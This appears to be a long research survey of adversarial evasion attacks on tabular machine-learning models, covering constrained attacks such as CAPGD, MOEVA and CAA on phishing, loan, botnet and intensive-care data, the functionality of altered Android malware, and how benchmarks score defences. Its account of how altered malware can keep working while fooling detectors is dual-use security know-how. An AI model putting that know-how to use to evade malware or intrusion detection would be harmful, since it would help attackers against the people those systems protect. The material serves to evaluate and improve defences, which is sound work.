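### A phishing URL by hand

The phishing URL from the first section has 24 characters, 17 of them in the hostname. Suppose the model's loss rises by 0.8 for each character added to the hostname length and falls by 0.2 for each character added to the URL length. Suppose also that the model answers "legitimate" once the loss has risen by 3, and that the budget is an L2 distance of nine characters. (Real attack code scales the features first, but characters are easier to follow.)

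An ordinary gradient step of size 10 changes the URL length by 10 × (−0.2) = −2 and the hostname length by 10 × 0.8 = +8. The new row has a URL length of 22 and a hostname length of 25, which is impossible because a hostname can't be longer than its URL. The penalty for breaking this rule is 25 − 22 = 3.

This penalty falls by 1 for each character added to the URL length and rises by 1 for each character added to the hostname length. Subtracting it from the loss changes the gradient to −0.2 + 1 = 0.8 for the URL length and 0.8 − 1 = −0.2 for the hostname length. A step of size 5 then raises the URL length by 4 to 26 and lowers the hostname length by 1 to 24, which satisfies the rule.

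The row still doesn't describe a real URL, because "http://" takes up seven characters and only two are left. A stricter rule would require the URL to be at least seven characters longer than the hostname. The penalty under that rule is 24 + 7 − 26 = 5, and another step of size 5 leads to a URL length of 30 and a hostname length of 23. An attacker can produce that row by adding six characters to the original hostname.

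| Row | URL length | Hostname length | Rise in loss | L2 distance | Valid? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 24 | 17 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Ordinary step | 22 | 25 | 6.8 | 8.2 | No |
| Step with the penalty | 26 | 24 | 5.2 | 7.3 | Only under the looser rule |
| Step with the stricter penalty | 30 | 23 | 3.6 | 8.5 | Yes |

Each correction reduces the rise in loss. If the loss had to rise by 5 before the model changed its answer, the third row would count as a successful attack under the looser rule, even though changing these two lengths within the budget could not produce a real URL that fools the model.

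### What CAPGD adds

CPGD had little success in 2021, and Simonetto and colleagues later suspected four causes: it reduced its step size on a fixed schedule, did not account for whether recent steps had helped, did not check the rules properly between steps, and always started from the original row. Their Constrained Adaptive PGD (CAPGD) addresses all four.

CAPGD starts with a step size of twice the perturbation budget and checks at set iterations whether to halve it. In a ten-iteration run, the published formula places these checks after iterations 3, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. The attack halves the step size if fewer than three-quarters of the updates since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss has not improved since the last check and the step size was not already reduced at that check.

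CAPGD also uses momentum, which carries part of the previous move into the next one. If z is the row that an ordinary projected step would reach, the attack moves to

$$x^{(k)} + 0.75\,(z - x^{(k)}) + 0.25\,(x^{(k)} - x^{(k-1)})$$

CAPGD then projects the result back into the budget and repairs any feature that a rule sets equal to a formula, such as the monthly instalment. Gradient steps tend to land near the right instalment but not exactly on it, so the repair calculates the correct figure and overwrites the old one. This can break other rules or push the row outside the budget, which the next projection corrects. CAPGD runs from two starting points, the original row and a random row within the budget, in case the area around one of them contains only invalid rows.

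The group removed these components one at a time. Removing the adaptive step size had the largest effect, raising the robust accuracy of TabNet, one of the neural networks in the study, from 10.2% to 42.3% on the intensive-care data (WiDS). As the rules would suggest, removing repair made a clear difference only on the loan data, where TabNet's robust accuracy rose from 6.3% to 30.4%. The rules described for the phishing data are inequalities and "if a then b" rules. The botnet rules include two equations, but each sets one sum of features equal to another, so repair has no single feature to overwrite.

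Across all datasets and models, CAPGD succeeded on every input on which CPGD or another gradient attack, LowProFool, succeeded, and on 6,597 more. CPGD succeeded on only 132 inputs and LowProFool on 3. For one phishing model, robust accuracy was 91.9% under CPGD and 10.9% under CAPGD.

That comparison is probably unfair to CPGD, because both attacks ran for only ten iterations. In a run that short, CPGD's published schedule divides the step size by ten after every iteration, starting from 0.05. If the code scales each gradient to length one, as L2 attacks usually do, the steps add up to at most 0.056, about a ninth of the 0.5 budget. In 2021 the group ran CPGD for 1,000 iterations, which allows about 140 steps at the largest size, and it fooled the loan model for nearly 10% of inputs. In the 2024 comparison it had no measurable effect on any of the loan models. The tests that removed one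 component at a time are better evidence that CAPGD's design helps.

### Searching without gradients

MOEVA, short for Multi-Objective Evolutionary Adversarial Attack, does not need gradients. It only needs the model's probability scores and the list of rules, so it can also attack random forests, which combine many decision trees and have no gradient to follow. For each altered row, MOEVA tries to minimise three numbers:

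$$g_1 = h(x), \quad g_2 = \lVert x - x_0 \rVert_p, \quad g_3 = \sum_i \text{penalty}(x, \omega_i)$$

The first is the probability the model assigns to the critical class, such as phishing. The second is the distance from the original row x₀, and the third is the total penalty. An attack succeeds when the probability is below the model's threshold, the distance is within the budget and the penalty is zero.

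MOEVA is a genetic algorithm, which improves a population of candidate rows over many generations. It starts with copies of the original row because the original already satisfies all the rules and the group found that this worked better than starting with random rows. In each generation, it creates new rows by combining feature values from two existing rows and then randomly altering some of them, while leaving immutable features unchanged and keeping each feature within its limits. When choosing which rows to keep, MOEVA favours a row if no other row is at least as good on all three numbers and better on at least one.

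The population can therefore contain one row that the model misclassifies but that breaks a rule, and another that is valid but still classified correctly. Combining them later may produce a valid row that the model misclassifies. In a gradient attack, the loss and the penalties can instead pull a single row in opposite directions until it stops improving.

MOEVA's disadvantage is that it needs much more computation than CAPGD. With 100 generations of 100 new rows, MOEVA needs about 10,000 model predictions per input, while ten iterations of CAPGD from two starting points need about 20 gradient calculations.

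### Combining the two in CAA

Constrained Adaptive Attack (CAA) runs CAPGD on every input, then runs MOEVA on the inputs where CAPGD failed. An attack counts as a success only if the final row satisfies all the rules, stays within the budget and is misclassified. *Constrained Adaptive Attacks* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier version that also included CPGD. It tests attackers with ten combinations of access to the model, the training data and the rules, including five in which the attacker doesn't know the rules.

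Simonetto and colleagues' main experiment, published in 2024, covered four datasets (phishing, loans, botnet traffic and intensive care) and five neural network designs. TabTransformer and TabNet use attention, which large language models also use. RLN and STG limit how much the model relies on individual features, and VIME learns partly from unlabelled data. The table shows robust accuracy in per cent and running time in seconds for six of the 20 combinations of dataset and model.

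| Dataset and model | Before attack | CAPGD | MOEVA | CAA | MOEVA time | CAA time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing, TabTransformer | 93.6 | 10.9 | 18.2 | 8.9 | 75 | 17 |
| Loans, VIME | 67.0 | 2.6 | 24.1 | 2.4 | 49 | 13 |
| Loans, STG | 66.4 | 55.5 | 55.4 | 53.6 | 60 | 57 |
| Botnet, VIME | 95.1 | 95.1 | 40.8 | 40.8 | 107 | 116 |
| Botnet, STG | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 105 | 119 |
| Intensive care, TabNet | 79.7 | 10.2 | 13.9 | 5.3 | 77 | 25 |

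According to the paper's abstract, CAA outperformed all existing attacks in 17 of the 20 combinations. In the full results, it was the sole winner in 14 and tied with MOEVA in three. No attack had any effect in two more. In the last, BF*, a search attack by another group, lowered the robust accuracy of the STG loan model to 53.0%, compared with 53.6% for CAA.

CAA's wins over CAPGD and MOEVA are expected because it runs both and keeps the successes of each. Apart from random variation, it can't do worse than either. BF* is an independent competitor, but the group itself says BF* doesn't support rules between features, so many of its rows may have been invalid.

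The time savings are more informative. CAA was up to five times faster than MOEVA alone, because CAPGD quickly handled the easy inputs. It was up to 418 times faster than BF*, which took nearly three hours on one model that CAA finished in 25 seconds. On the botnet data, where CAPGD never succeeded, running it first added 8% to 16% to MOEVA's time.

Simonetto and colleagues argue that any new defence for tabular models should be tested against at least CAA. The results support this for data with rules like these, but passing it at one setting is weak evidence of robustness.

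### The settings that TabularBench fixes

Simonetto and colleagues run CAA in TabularBench with ten gradient iterations, 100 generations of search and an L2 budget of 0.5. The CAA paper reports how changing these settings affects undefended models.

Increasing the number of gradient iterations from 10 to 100 had little effect, lowering robust accuracy by less than four percentage points in every case. The perturbation budget matters much more, as these robust accuracies show.

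| Dataset and model | Budget 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing, STG | 81.4 | 58.0 | 16.1 | 0.0 |
| Intensive care, RLN | 69.8 | 60.9 | 41.5 | 2.2 |
| Loans, STG | 59.5 | 53.6 | 38.5 | 48.9 |
| Botnet, STG | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 |

If the code scales features to between 0 and 1, a budget of 0.5 is too small to switch a yes/no feature, like the group's 2021 budget for the loans. Part of the phishing model's sharp drop between budgets of 0.5 and 1 may come from the attack becoming able to switch these features.

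The number of generations has the most uneven effect.

| Dataset and model | 50 generations | 100 | 200 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Botnet, RLN | 95.8 | 94.0 | 24.1 | 0.0 |
| Botnet, VIME | 76.0 | 40.8 | 6.0 | 0.2 |
| Phishing, VIME | 53.8 | 49.5 | 34.7 | 28.5 |
| Loans, TabTransformer | 10.6 | 7.9 | 8.3 | 10.5 |
| Botnet, STG | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 |

The RLN botnet detector appears almost perfectly robust with TabularBench's setting of 100 generations, but it fails on every input with 1,000. In 2021, the same group had found that MOEVA's success rate against a different botnet detector rose from 12.9% with 100 generations to 99.5% with 500, and they chose 1,000 for that dataset. Going back to 100 saves little time. MOEVA took 98 seconds on the RLN detector, so 1,000 generations would take about 16 minutes if time grows in proportion to generations.

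### Other ideas of a good attack

For CAA, a good attack quickly finds a valid row within the budget for as many inputs as possible. All such rows count equally, even those that would look odd to a loan officer.

*TabAttackBench* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) also measures how noticeable an attack's changes are. It runs five attacks on four models and eleven datasets, some with only numerical features and some with categorical features as well, and reports success rates alongside four measures of imperceptibility. Proximity is the distance between the altered row and the original, and sparsity is the number of features that changed. Deviation is how far the altered row lies from the usual distribution of the data. Sensitivity is how much the attack changes features that normally vary little, where even a small change stands out.

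He and colleagues include attacks that maximise the loss within a fixed budget, such as PGD, and attacks that look for the smallest change that fools the model. For the second type, the main result is the size and visibility of the change. The success rate alone means little, because an attack with no limit on its changes can nearly always succeed eventually.

An impossible row can still score well on imperceptibility. The row with a 22-character URL and a 25-character hostname would score at least as well on sparsity and proximity as the valid row with a 30-character URL and a 23-character hostname. Deviation, a statistical measure, might give the impossible row a poor score because hostnames in real data are never longer than their URLs, but a rule would reject it. None of the standard white-box attacks that He and colleagues describe takes a list of domain rules as input.

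LowProFool, one of those attacks, shows how much the choice of goal matters. It favors changes to features that people are less likely to notice. In the 2024 comparison with CAPGD, it ran for 20,000 iterations and succeeded on three inputs, but success in that experiment did not depend on how noticeable the changes were.

Whether an attack on tabular data needs to be imperceptible depends on whether anyone will inspect the row. A bank employee may review a loan application, while a botnet detector may process traffic that nobody inspects. Simonetto and colleagues accept that imperceptibility matters where people check the inputs, but point out that nobody had tested the measures proposed up to 2024 against human judgement. They chose L2 distance because it was the most established measure. The four measures in TabAttackBench describe a change in more detail than L2 alone, but a good score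 on them does not prove that a loan officer would miss the change.

*Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* takes a different approach, looking for a single change that works on many inputs. Nishad, Mukhoty and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation*, published in October of that year, try to find the smallest set of changes δ that an attacker can add to every row of a class, so that each altered row satisfies the rules and fools the model:

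$$\min_\delta \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \delta \rVert_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad g(x_i + \delta) \le b \ \text{ and } \ y f(x_i + \delta) < 0 \ \text{ for all } i$$

The functions g and limits b express the rules. The true class y is +1 or −1 and f is the model's score, so yf is negative when the model is wrong. The method has no fixed budget because it is designed to keep the change small.

The method also handles penalties differently from CPGD, where every penalty has the same fixed weight. If a change raises the loss by more than the penalty costs, CPGD can settle on a row that breaks a rule. Nishad and colleagues use an augmented Lagrangian, a standard optimisation technique. For a rule that a row exceeds by v, it adds a cost of

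$$\lambda v + \tfrac{\rho}{2} v^2$$

The weight λ rises while the violation continues, so the penalty for breaking the rule steadily increases. Users can also set ρ separately for each rule to enforce some more strictly than others.

Nishad and colleagues tested their method on loans, network traffic, medical diagnosis and industrial control systems. They report success rates between 2.9 and 47.9 percentage points above the strongest competing method, and running times at least 45 times shorter than the most efficient competitor. These figures are for universal changes, so they don't show how the method compares with CAA, which tailors its changes to each input. They also offer a version for individual inputs and report strong gains for it.

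Whether a universal attack, which makes the same change to every input, can satisfy a constraint depends on the constraint. Adding six characters to every hostname and every URL keeps each hostname shorter than its URL. But adding $1,000 to every loan at 1% a month should raise the instalment by $33.21 over 36 months and by $22.24 over 60, so no single change to the instalment fits both. A model could therefore resist all universal attacks on loan data because they break the instalment formula, and still be easy to fool with changes tailored to one application.

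A universal attack tests whether a fraudster could sell one recipe to many customers, while CAA measures how many individual inputs are vulnerable. A package should state which of these its attack code measures, because a defence may do well on one and badly on the other.

### Signs that an attack is too weak

A failed attack counts in the model's favour, so anyone choosing attack code for a benchmark has to check that the attack fails because the model is robust, not because the attack is weak. The simplest check is to run the attack for longer. If robust accuracy keeps falling, as it did for the RLN botnet detector, the original search was too short and its score overstated the model's robustness. A package can report scores for several search lengths and use a length beyond which searching longer makes little difference.

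The STG loan model's robust accuracy rose from 38.5% to 48.9% when the perturbation budget increased from 1 to 5. The larger budget allows every row that the smaller one does, so the increase reflects a failure of the attack, and the true robust accuracy at a budget of 5 is at most 38.5%. Simonetto and colleagues warn that CAA can produce invalid rows at large budgets because limits on single features can conflict with rules between features.

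Robust accuracy should not rise with more generations either, but it did for the TabTransformer loan model. The group found that MOEVA had probably discarded successful rows to make room for others. With a population ten times as large, MOEVA's success rate no longer fell as the search continued, but the attack took 3.4 times as long. Saving each successful row as soon as it appears should also prevent the loss.

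Another warning sign is an indirect attack that beats a direct one. The group attacked a random forest for loans directly with MOEVA and reduced its robust accuracy to 22.3%. They then tried rows they had designed to fool neural networks, and the most effective set reduced it to 5.3%. The direct attack had access to the forest's own scores, so it should have found at least as many weaknesses.

Removing some of the rules can show why an attack fails completely. CAPGD never fooled the TabNet botnet detector under all 360 rules. With only the 34 rules that limit packets to 1,500 bytes, it reduced robust accuracy to 31.4%. With one equation linking 90 features as the only rule, it failed completely again. MOEVA fooled the same detector on every input with all the rules in force, so valid adversarial examples existed and CAPGD failed to find them.

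The STG botnet detector is harder to interpret, because its robust accuracy stayed at 95.3% in every test, including those with a perturbation budget of 5, with 1,000 generations, or with fewer rules. It may be robust, or it may rely mainly on features that the benchmark treats as immutable. The second explanation is plausible because STG selects a subset of features, and if it is right, the score holds only if real attackers can't change those features. One way to investigate would be to remove the perturbation budget and then unfreeze features in groups until the attack succeeds.

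Including a control also helps. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) used CAPGD and CAA against tabular models pretrained by other researchers, and added an "identity attack" that submits the original rows unchanged. An attack that does no better than this control provides no evidence about robustness.

TabularBench's malware results need this kind of scrutiny. Simonetto and colleagues describe all five undefended malware models as completely robust, because CAA lowered their accuracy by at most two percentage points. In 2021, MOEVA fooled a random forest on 39.3% of inputs from the same malware data, with the same number of generations and a budget of 0.2 instead of 0.5. The neural networks may be harder to fool than the forest, or CAA may have been too weak to find the networks' weaknesses. Many of the malware features are yes/no entries, which a budget of 0.5 may not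 allow the attack to change.

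## Checking that a released attack produces working objects

An attack that produces broken objects makes a model look less robust than it is, because the score includes successes that no attacker could use. Checking the altered rows against a list of constraints can miss this problem. In Android malware detection, for example, a row often records which permissions, web addresses and system functions an app contains. Adding a web address changes one entry from 0 to 1, and the new row may obey every constraint. But the attack code must also write that address into a real app, and Android will reject the app if the code puts the address in a part of the program that cannot hold text.

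In *DroidBreaker*, Scano, Soi and colleagues (2026) found this fault in ADE, an attack released in 2020, when they reran several published attacks on Android malware detectors and tested whether the altered apps still worked.

Pierazzi and colleagues had already proved that if an altered object works and fools the model, its row in the table must also fool the model, provided the rules for the table are no stricter than those for real objects. They also proved that a successful row guarantees a successful object only if the attacker can change each feature to any value without affecting the others. Side effects usually prevent this in software.

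### Four levels of testing

An altered object can fail at several points. The first two levels below are often called smoke testing, and the other two are often called runtime testing. The network column lists possible equivalent tests.

| Test | Android app | Network attack |
|---|---|---|
| It can be built | The altered files form a complete app | The packets have valid headers and lengths |
| The system accepts it | A phone installs the app | The target does not discard the packets |
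| It runs | The app starts and does not crash | The exchange between the two machines completes |
| It behaves as the original did | The app calls the same system functions | The attack has the same effect on a target in an isolated laboratory |

The last level is the hardest, because no general procedure can decide whether two programs always behave in the same way. Pierazzi and colleagues therefore define equivalence relative to a set of tests. If z is the original app, z′ the altered one and Υ the set of tests, the two are equivalent when

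$$[\![z]\!]^{\tau} = [\![z']\!]^{\tau} \quad \text{for every test } \tau \in \Upsilon$$

The brackets stand for what the app does during test τ. Two apps can be equivalent under one set of tests but differ under a stricter one. A functional rate, the share of altered objects that still behave like the originals, therefore means little unless readers know which tests were used.

Some researchers argue that their attack preserves behaviour by design. Pierazzi and colleagues designed theirs so that the phone never runs the code the attack adds. They also installed and started the altered apps on an emulator, a program that imitates a phone, but described this as a smoke test that could not explore every path through an app. The design argument is useful, but it cannot reveal bugs in the implementation.

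Researchers also disagree about whether it is enough for an altered app to work. Scano and colleagues treat two of Pierazzi and colleagues' requirements, plausibility and surviving ordinary filters, as optional. They argue that no machine-learning malware detector yet applies such filters, such as one that removes code that never runs, and that nobody has asked analysts whether the altered apps look natural.

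### What earlier authors tested and released

Scano and colleagues surveyed ten earlier attacks on Android detectors. They found public attack code for five, but none of the ten came with the code for its functionality tests. According to their table, all ten groups checked that they could rebuild the altered apps, and two did no other check. Four examined the logs that Android keeps while an app runs. None compared the system functions that the original and altered apps called.

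The survey may be slightly too harsh. For example, it records no launch test for a 2017 attack by Yang and colleagues, but Pierazzi and colleagues say that group installed and ran each app. The finding about missing test code does not depend on such details, and it matters more for a replication package. A researcher who reruns an attack and gets an app that crashes cannot tell whether the attack or the new setup is at fault without the original tests and a few apps known to pass them.

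Li and Li (2020), in *Adversarial Deep Ensemble*, altered 800 malicious apps and checked whether ten of them, selected at random, still worked. They excluded two because the originals did not run on the emulator. Of the other eight altered apps, three ran, two installed but failed to run, and three could not be installed. Li and Li concluded that preserving malicious functionality needed more research. This warning appears in the paper's discussion, after the tables that compare defences, so a reader who took only the scores would miss it.

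### Rerunning the released attacks

Scano and colleagues ran each original app and its altered version on the same phone, a OnePlus 6 with Android 11. They used a real phone because some malware hides its behaviour on an emulator and some apps lack the files needed to run on one. One program opened each app and worked through its screens in a fixed order for four minutes, while a second program recorded calls to a list of security-related system functions.

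An altered app passed if its log contained no fatal error, no log message showed that code meant to stay inactive had run, and its record included every monitored function that the original had called. Extra calls did not count as a failure.

The researchers tried to build 100 altered apps with each attack except ADE, and ran the slower tests on up to 50 of them. The table gives their results, including those for DroidBreaker, the attack they proposed.

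| Attack | Built and installed | Ran without a fatal error | Made the original's calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pierazzi and colleagues, as released | 4 of 100 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| The same, after one fix | 100 of 100 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| The same, after a second fix | 100 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 32 of 50 |
| ADE, using apps its authors released | 100 of 100 | 20 of 50 | 8 of 50 |
| AdvDroidZero | 66 of 100 | 42 of 50 | 28 of 50 |
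| DroidBreaker | 100 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 46 of 50 |

The code by Pierazzi and colleagues built four apps when the target was DREBIN, and none when it was SecSVM, a version of DREBIN hardened to make attackers change more features. Scano and colleagues traced the failures to a condition in the added code that another tool in the process could not handle. They made a small correction that let all 100 apps build and install, but every app they then ran failed at startup. The process had added copies of Android's classes with an invalid setting, and the phone could not load them. After they removed those classes, all 50 apps ran.

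The first correction shows how smoke tests can mislead. If Scano and colleagues had checked only that the apps installed, they would have reported a functional rate of 100% for an attack whose apps could not start.

The paper's table shows that 32 of 50 apps (64%) kept their behaviour after the second correction, but the text gives 38 (76%). Nothing in the paper shows which figure is right.

ADE produced no working packages from the researchers' own datasets, so they tested altered apps that ADE's developers had published. The perfect score in the first column therefore only shows that the published apps could be installed. Thirty of the 50 crashed when run. Some contained text in the wrong place, and others referred to parts of the program by names that no longer existed. The other 40% ran, which is close to the three in eight that Li and Li had reported six years earlier. The share fell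 to 16% when the researchers compared function calls.

About a third of the apps produced by AdvDroidZero, an attack published in 2023, failed the smoke test. In the runtime sample, eight of its apps had fatal errors and another 14 ran but did not make all the original calls. Scano and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to added blocks of code that were incompatible with the rest of the app.

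### Small samples and a rival method

With only 50 apps, these functional rates are imprecise. A result of 28 in 50 has a 95% confidence interval of about 42% to 69%. The interval for ADE is about 8% to 29%, so chance alone does not explain its failures. DroidBreaker's advantage over the repaired attack by Pierazzi and colleagues is clear if 32 of that attack's apps passed, but borderline if 38 did.

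Scano and colleagues also had an interest in the outcome, since they were presenting a competing attack. They designed the test, made the repairs and chose the phone. It counts in their favour that they repaired the rival's code, because the rival would have looked much worse if they had reported only the four apps it built before the repairs. The condition about inactive code also worked against their own attack, since the log messages used to check it come from code that DroidBreaker adds. Even so, a rerun by a group with no attack of its own would be more convincing.

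The test can produce false failures. An app may behave differently from one run to the next because a server is slow or an advertisement changes, and a single missing call is enough to fail it. Scano and colleagues do not report how often an unaltered app fails when compared with itself, which would measure this directly. Four of DroidBreaker's apps failed, two because a tool damaged them even when the researchers rebuilt them without changes, and two because of gaps in the recording. If chance differences were common, many more should have failed, so chance probably does not explain most of the other attacks' failures.

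False passes are harder to estimate. If a malicious function did not start within four minutes in the original app, the test would not detect its absence from the altered one. The test also checks which functions an app called, but the same calls can have different results. A stricter test would confirm that the altered app still does the harm that led researchers to label the original malicious.

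It is also unclear whether the attack by Pierazzi and colleagues ever worked as described. In their original study, between 73% and 90% of the alterations finished without errors from the main tool, depending on the target and settings, and they report that altered apps installed and started on their emulator. Years later, another group using different software versions could build only 4%. The released code may have depended on a setup that was not fully specified, or older versions of Android may have accepted classes that Android 11 rejects. The rerun is therefore good evidence of what a user of the package gets now, but weaker evidence about the apps made in 2019.

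The results also cover a limited range of apps. Scano and colleagues excluded apps protected by packing, which hides or compresses the code, and chose apps compatible with their phone's version of Android. Altering packed apps without breaking them would probably be harder.

### Correcting the success rate

Scano and colleagues used the functional rate to correct the attack success rate. On the older of their two datasets, AdvDroidZero fooled DREBIN on 84% of apps, and 56% of its tested apps kept their behaviour. The estimated share that did both is

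$$0.84 \times 0.56 = 0.47$$

The paper reports 48%. Many of its other corrected figures are also slightly higher than a rate of 56% would give. The rate is an average over two datasets, so the authors may have multiplied by an unrounded value closer to 57%. The correction lowers one of DroidBreaker's success rates from 94% to 86%. On the second dataset, from the ELSA malware detection competition, AdvDroidZero's success rate against DREBIN falls from 31% to 18%.

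Multiplying the two rates assumes that apps that fool the detector are as likely to work as apps that do not. If 84 of 100 altered apps fool the detector and 56 work, multiplying gives about 47 that do both. The true number could be anywhere from 40 to 56, since at most 16 of the working apps can have failed to fool the detector. It is below 47 if larger changes make an app both more likely to fool the detector and more likely to break. A package can avoid this assumption by recording both outcomes for each app and counting the apps that succeed on both.

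The corrected success rate may also be too high for another reason. Only 66 of 100 AdvDroidZero apps passed the smoke test, so a random sample of 50 would contain about 33 that could be installed. But 42 of the 50 apps in the runtime test ran without a fatal error, so the sample probably came mainly from apps that had already passed the smoke test. In that case, the functional rate among all altered apps is about 0.66 × 0.56, or 37%. If the original 84% includes apps that could not be installed, the corrected success rate falls to about 31%.

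Sampling error widens the range further. Even if 56% is the right kind of rate to use, its confidence interval puts the corrected success rate between about 35% and 58%. A benchmark should publish this range or test more apps, especially when defences differ by only a few percentage points.

### What broken apps do to comparisons of defences

The proportion of broken apps probably differs between defences, because robust models often force an attack to make different or larger changes. Correcting for broken apps could therefore change the ranking of the defences as well as raise their robustness scores.

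The original study by Pierazzi and colleagues reports a 100% success rate against both DREBIN and its hardened version, but only among apps for which their main tool did not fail. When the attack aimed only to cross the detector's decision boundary, the tool finished without errors for 89.5% of apps against DREBIN and 80.4% against the hardened version. With a more demanding target score, the shares were 85% and 73.3%. Counting the tool's failures as failed attacks makes the success rate about 9 to 12 percentage points lower against the hardened version, whereas excluding them makes the defence appear to have no effect on the success rate.

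Both ways of counting are defensible. If a defence forces an attacker to make more changes, and so break more apps, that could be a real benefit. But Pierazzi and colleagues attribute the broken apps to bugs in a research tool, which an attacker with better software might avoid. Reporting both figures lets readers see how much of a defence's apparent benefit depends on the attacker's tools.

Correcting ADE's scores for broken apps might favour the undefended network. One of the paper's strongest attacks made an average of about 2,600 changes per app against an ordinary, undefended neural network, but only 45 against a defended one called dADE-MA. The ten apps in the paper's functionality check came from the attack on dADE-MA, and of those that could be tested, fewer than half ran. Apps with thousands of changes may break even more often. If they do, the published scores understate the undefended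 network's robustness more than the defended one's, and so exaggerate the benefit of the defence.

Even a working app may not have the intended features. Scano and colleagues found that the attack by Pierazzi and colleagues was expected to change an average of 5.0 features to fool DREBIN, but the finished apps had an average of 20.7 changes. Against the hardened version of DREBIN, the figures were 13.3 and 26.6. The extra changes came from supporting code that the process added. A benchmark should therefore recompute the features from the finished app and score the defence on those.

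### Intrusion detectors and broken packets

Studies of network intrusion detection often don't produce any altered traffic. The model typically reads a summary of a flow (the packets exchanged between two machines), and the attack changes only that summary. This can help test how sensitive a model is to its inputs, but some authors use the results to recommend detectors.

Raj, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, compared two neural networks and a random forest on 1.2 million flows. They used PGD and its one-step relative FGSM, without domain constraints. At the smallest perturbation budget, FGSM lowered the accuracy of the network they call a CNN from 99.1% to 95.5%. The random forest's accuracy fell from 99.98% to 26.8% on the rows altered to attack the CNN. They recommended CNNs for production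 systems.

These attacks would produce impossible flows even with a tiny budget. FGSM moves every feature that affects the loss by the full budget, and the 30 features include a code for the network protocol. The code must be a whole number, and a small shift turns it into a fraction that matches no protocol. The table also contains the minimum, average and maximum packet length. These are equal if all the packets in a flow have the same length, and moving them in different directions can then make the minimum larger than the maximum.

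Raj and colleagues give conflicting accounts of this problem. In the methods section, they describe the changes as modest adjustments that an attacker could plausibly make while keeping the attack working. In the limitations section, they dismiss the need for adaptive attacks because FGSM and PGD "will still result in broken network packet samples". That objection also applies to the experiments behind their recommendation. The random forest may be fragile, but the study cannot show whether any working attack would exploit the weakness.

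Alatawi (2026), in *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS*, is more careful about what such tests measure. The study applies eight unconstrained attacks to 15 models and several defences, and states that it evaluates robustness at the level of features, not whether an attacker could send the resulting packets. Its best defence lowered the average attack success rate to 3%. (The starting point is 41% in the abstract but 56% in the results.)

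That defence learned to sort flows into normal traffic, ordinary attacks and altered attacks. A separate classifier identified with 97% accuracy which of the eight methods had altered a flow, so the methods evidently leave recognisable traces. Some of these traces may be signs of impossible traffic, such as a fractional number of packets. A model that learned to spot those signs would score well in this experiment, but they would not help it detect altered traffic that works, which doesn't contain them. Alatawi leaves attacks that follow network protocols to future work. Until someone runs them, the 3% could reflect resistance to attackers, recognition of impossible traffic, or both.

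## Scoring and comparing defences

A useful defence makes attacks fail more often and still lets the model perform its ordinary task. Benchmarks usually reduce this to one number, robust accuracy, which depends on which inputs the researchers attack, how they treat attacks that produce impossible inputs, and how the model handles unattacked inputs.

### The scoring rule

TabularBench calculates robust accuracy in four steps:

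1. Take the test rows that belong to the critical class, such as phishing URLs.
2. Count the rows that the model already misclassifies as errors, and leave them unattacked.
3. Attack the remaining rows. An attack succeeds if the final row obeys every constraint, stays within the perturbation budget and fools the model.
4. If the final row is invalid, put the original row back and count it as correctly classified.

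If there are N rows, the model classifies C of them correctly before the attack, and the attack succeeds on S of those, then

$$\text{robust accuracy} = \frac{C - S}{N}$$

Suppose a model recognises 930 of 1,000 phishing URLs. One attack obeys the constraints and finds valid adversarial examples for 450 of them. A second attack ignores the constraints and fools the model on 800, but only 60 of its altered rows describe possible URLs. The same model can then receive three different scores.

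| Attack | Treatment of invalid rows | Calculation | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys the constraints | None produced | (930 − 450) / 1,000 | 48% |
| Ignores the constraints | Count as successes | (930 − 800) / 1,000 | 13% |
| Ignores the constraints | Discard | (930 − 60) / 1,000 | 87% |

The 13% understates the model's robustness, because 740 of the 800 successes are URLs that nobody could register. Discarding those rows is correct, but the resulting 87% overstates robustness because this attack did not search for valid URLs. The first attack shows that valid adversarial examples exist for at least 450 URLs, so the true robust accuracy is at most 48%.

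### Rankings with and without the constraints

Simonetto and colleagues measured the filtering error by attacking every model with and without the constraints. They appear to have discarded invalid rows both times, since the attacks without constraints almost always gave higher scores. These are the results for the undefended phishing models, in per cent.

| Model | Before attack | Attack ignores constraints | Attack obeys constraints |
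|---|---|---|---|
| RLN | 94.4 | 90.1 | 10.8 |
| TabTransformer | 93.6 | 82.5 | 8.9 |
| STG | 93.3 | 59.6 | 58.0 |
| VIME | 92.5 | 53.3 | 49.5 |
| TabNet | 93.4 | 29.9 | 11.0 |

The two models that look strongest in the middle column are the weakest in the last column. Someone choosing a phishing detector by the filtered scores would pick RLN, but the proper attack succeeds on almost nine in ten of the URLs that RLN had recognised.

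The same error can make a useful defence look harmful. Adversarial training raised RLN's robust accuracy from 10.8% to 56.2% under the attack that obeys the constraints, but seemed to lower it from 90.1% to 56.6% under the attack that ignores them. This is probably because impossible rows easily fool the undefended model, so the attack returns those rows and the filter discards them.

On the loan data, the attack without constraints had almost no effect on any model, defended or not. Under that attack, adversarial training raised TabTransformer's accuracy from 69.5% to 73.9%. With the constraints enforced, it raised accuracy from 7.9% to 70.3%.

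### What TabularBench found about defences

TabularBench combines its five neural network designs with two kinds of training, standard and adversarial, and with six ways of adding synthetic rows to the training data. Five of these use a model trained to imitate the real data: WGAN, TableGAN, CTGAN, TVAE and GOGGLE. The sixth, Cutmix, is much simpler and takes half of each new row's features from one real row and half from another of the same class. The appendix gives results for 270 such models on four datasets. The experiment covers only neural networks, although XGBoost, a widely used method based on decision trees, separated the classes best on four of the five datasets before any attack.

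The table shows how adversarial training alone changed robust accuracy, in per cent.

| Model | Loans | Phishing | Intensive care | Botnet | Malware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 7.9 → 70.3 | 8.9 → 56.7 | 45.9 → 65.1 | 95.3 → 95.3 | 94 → 95 |
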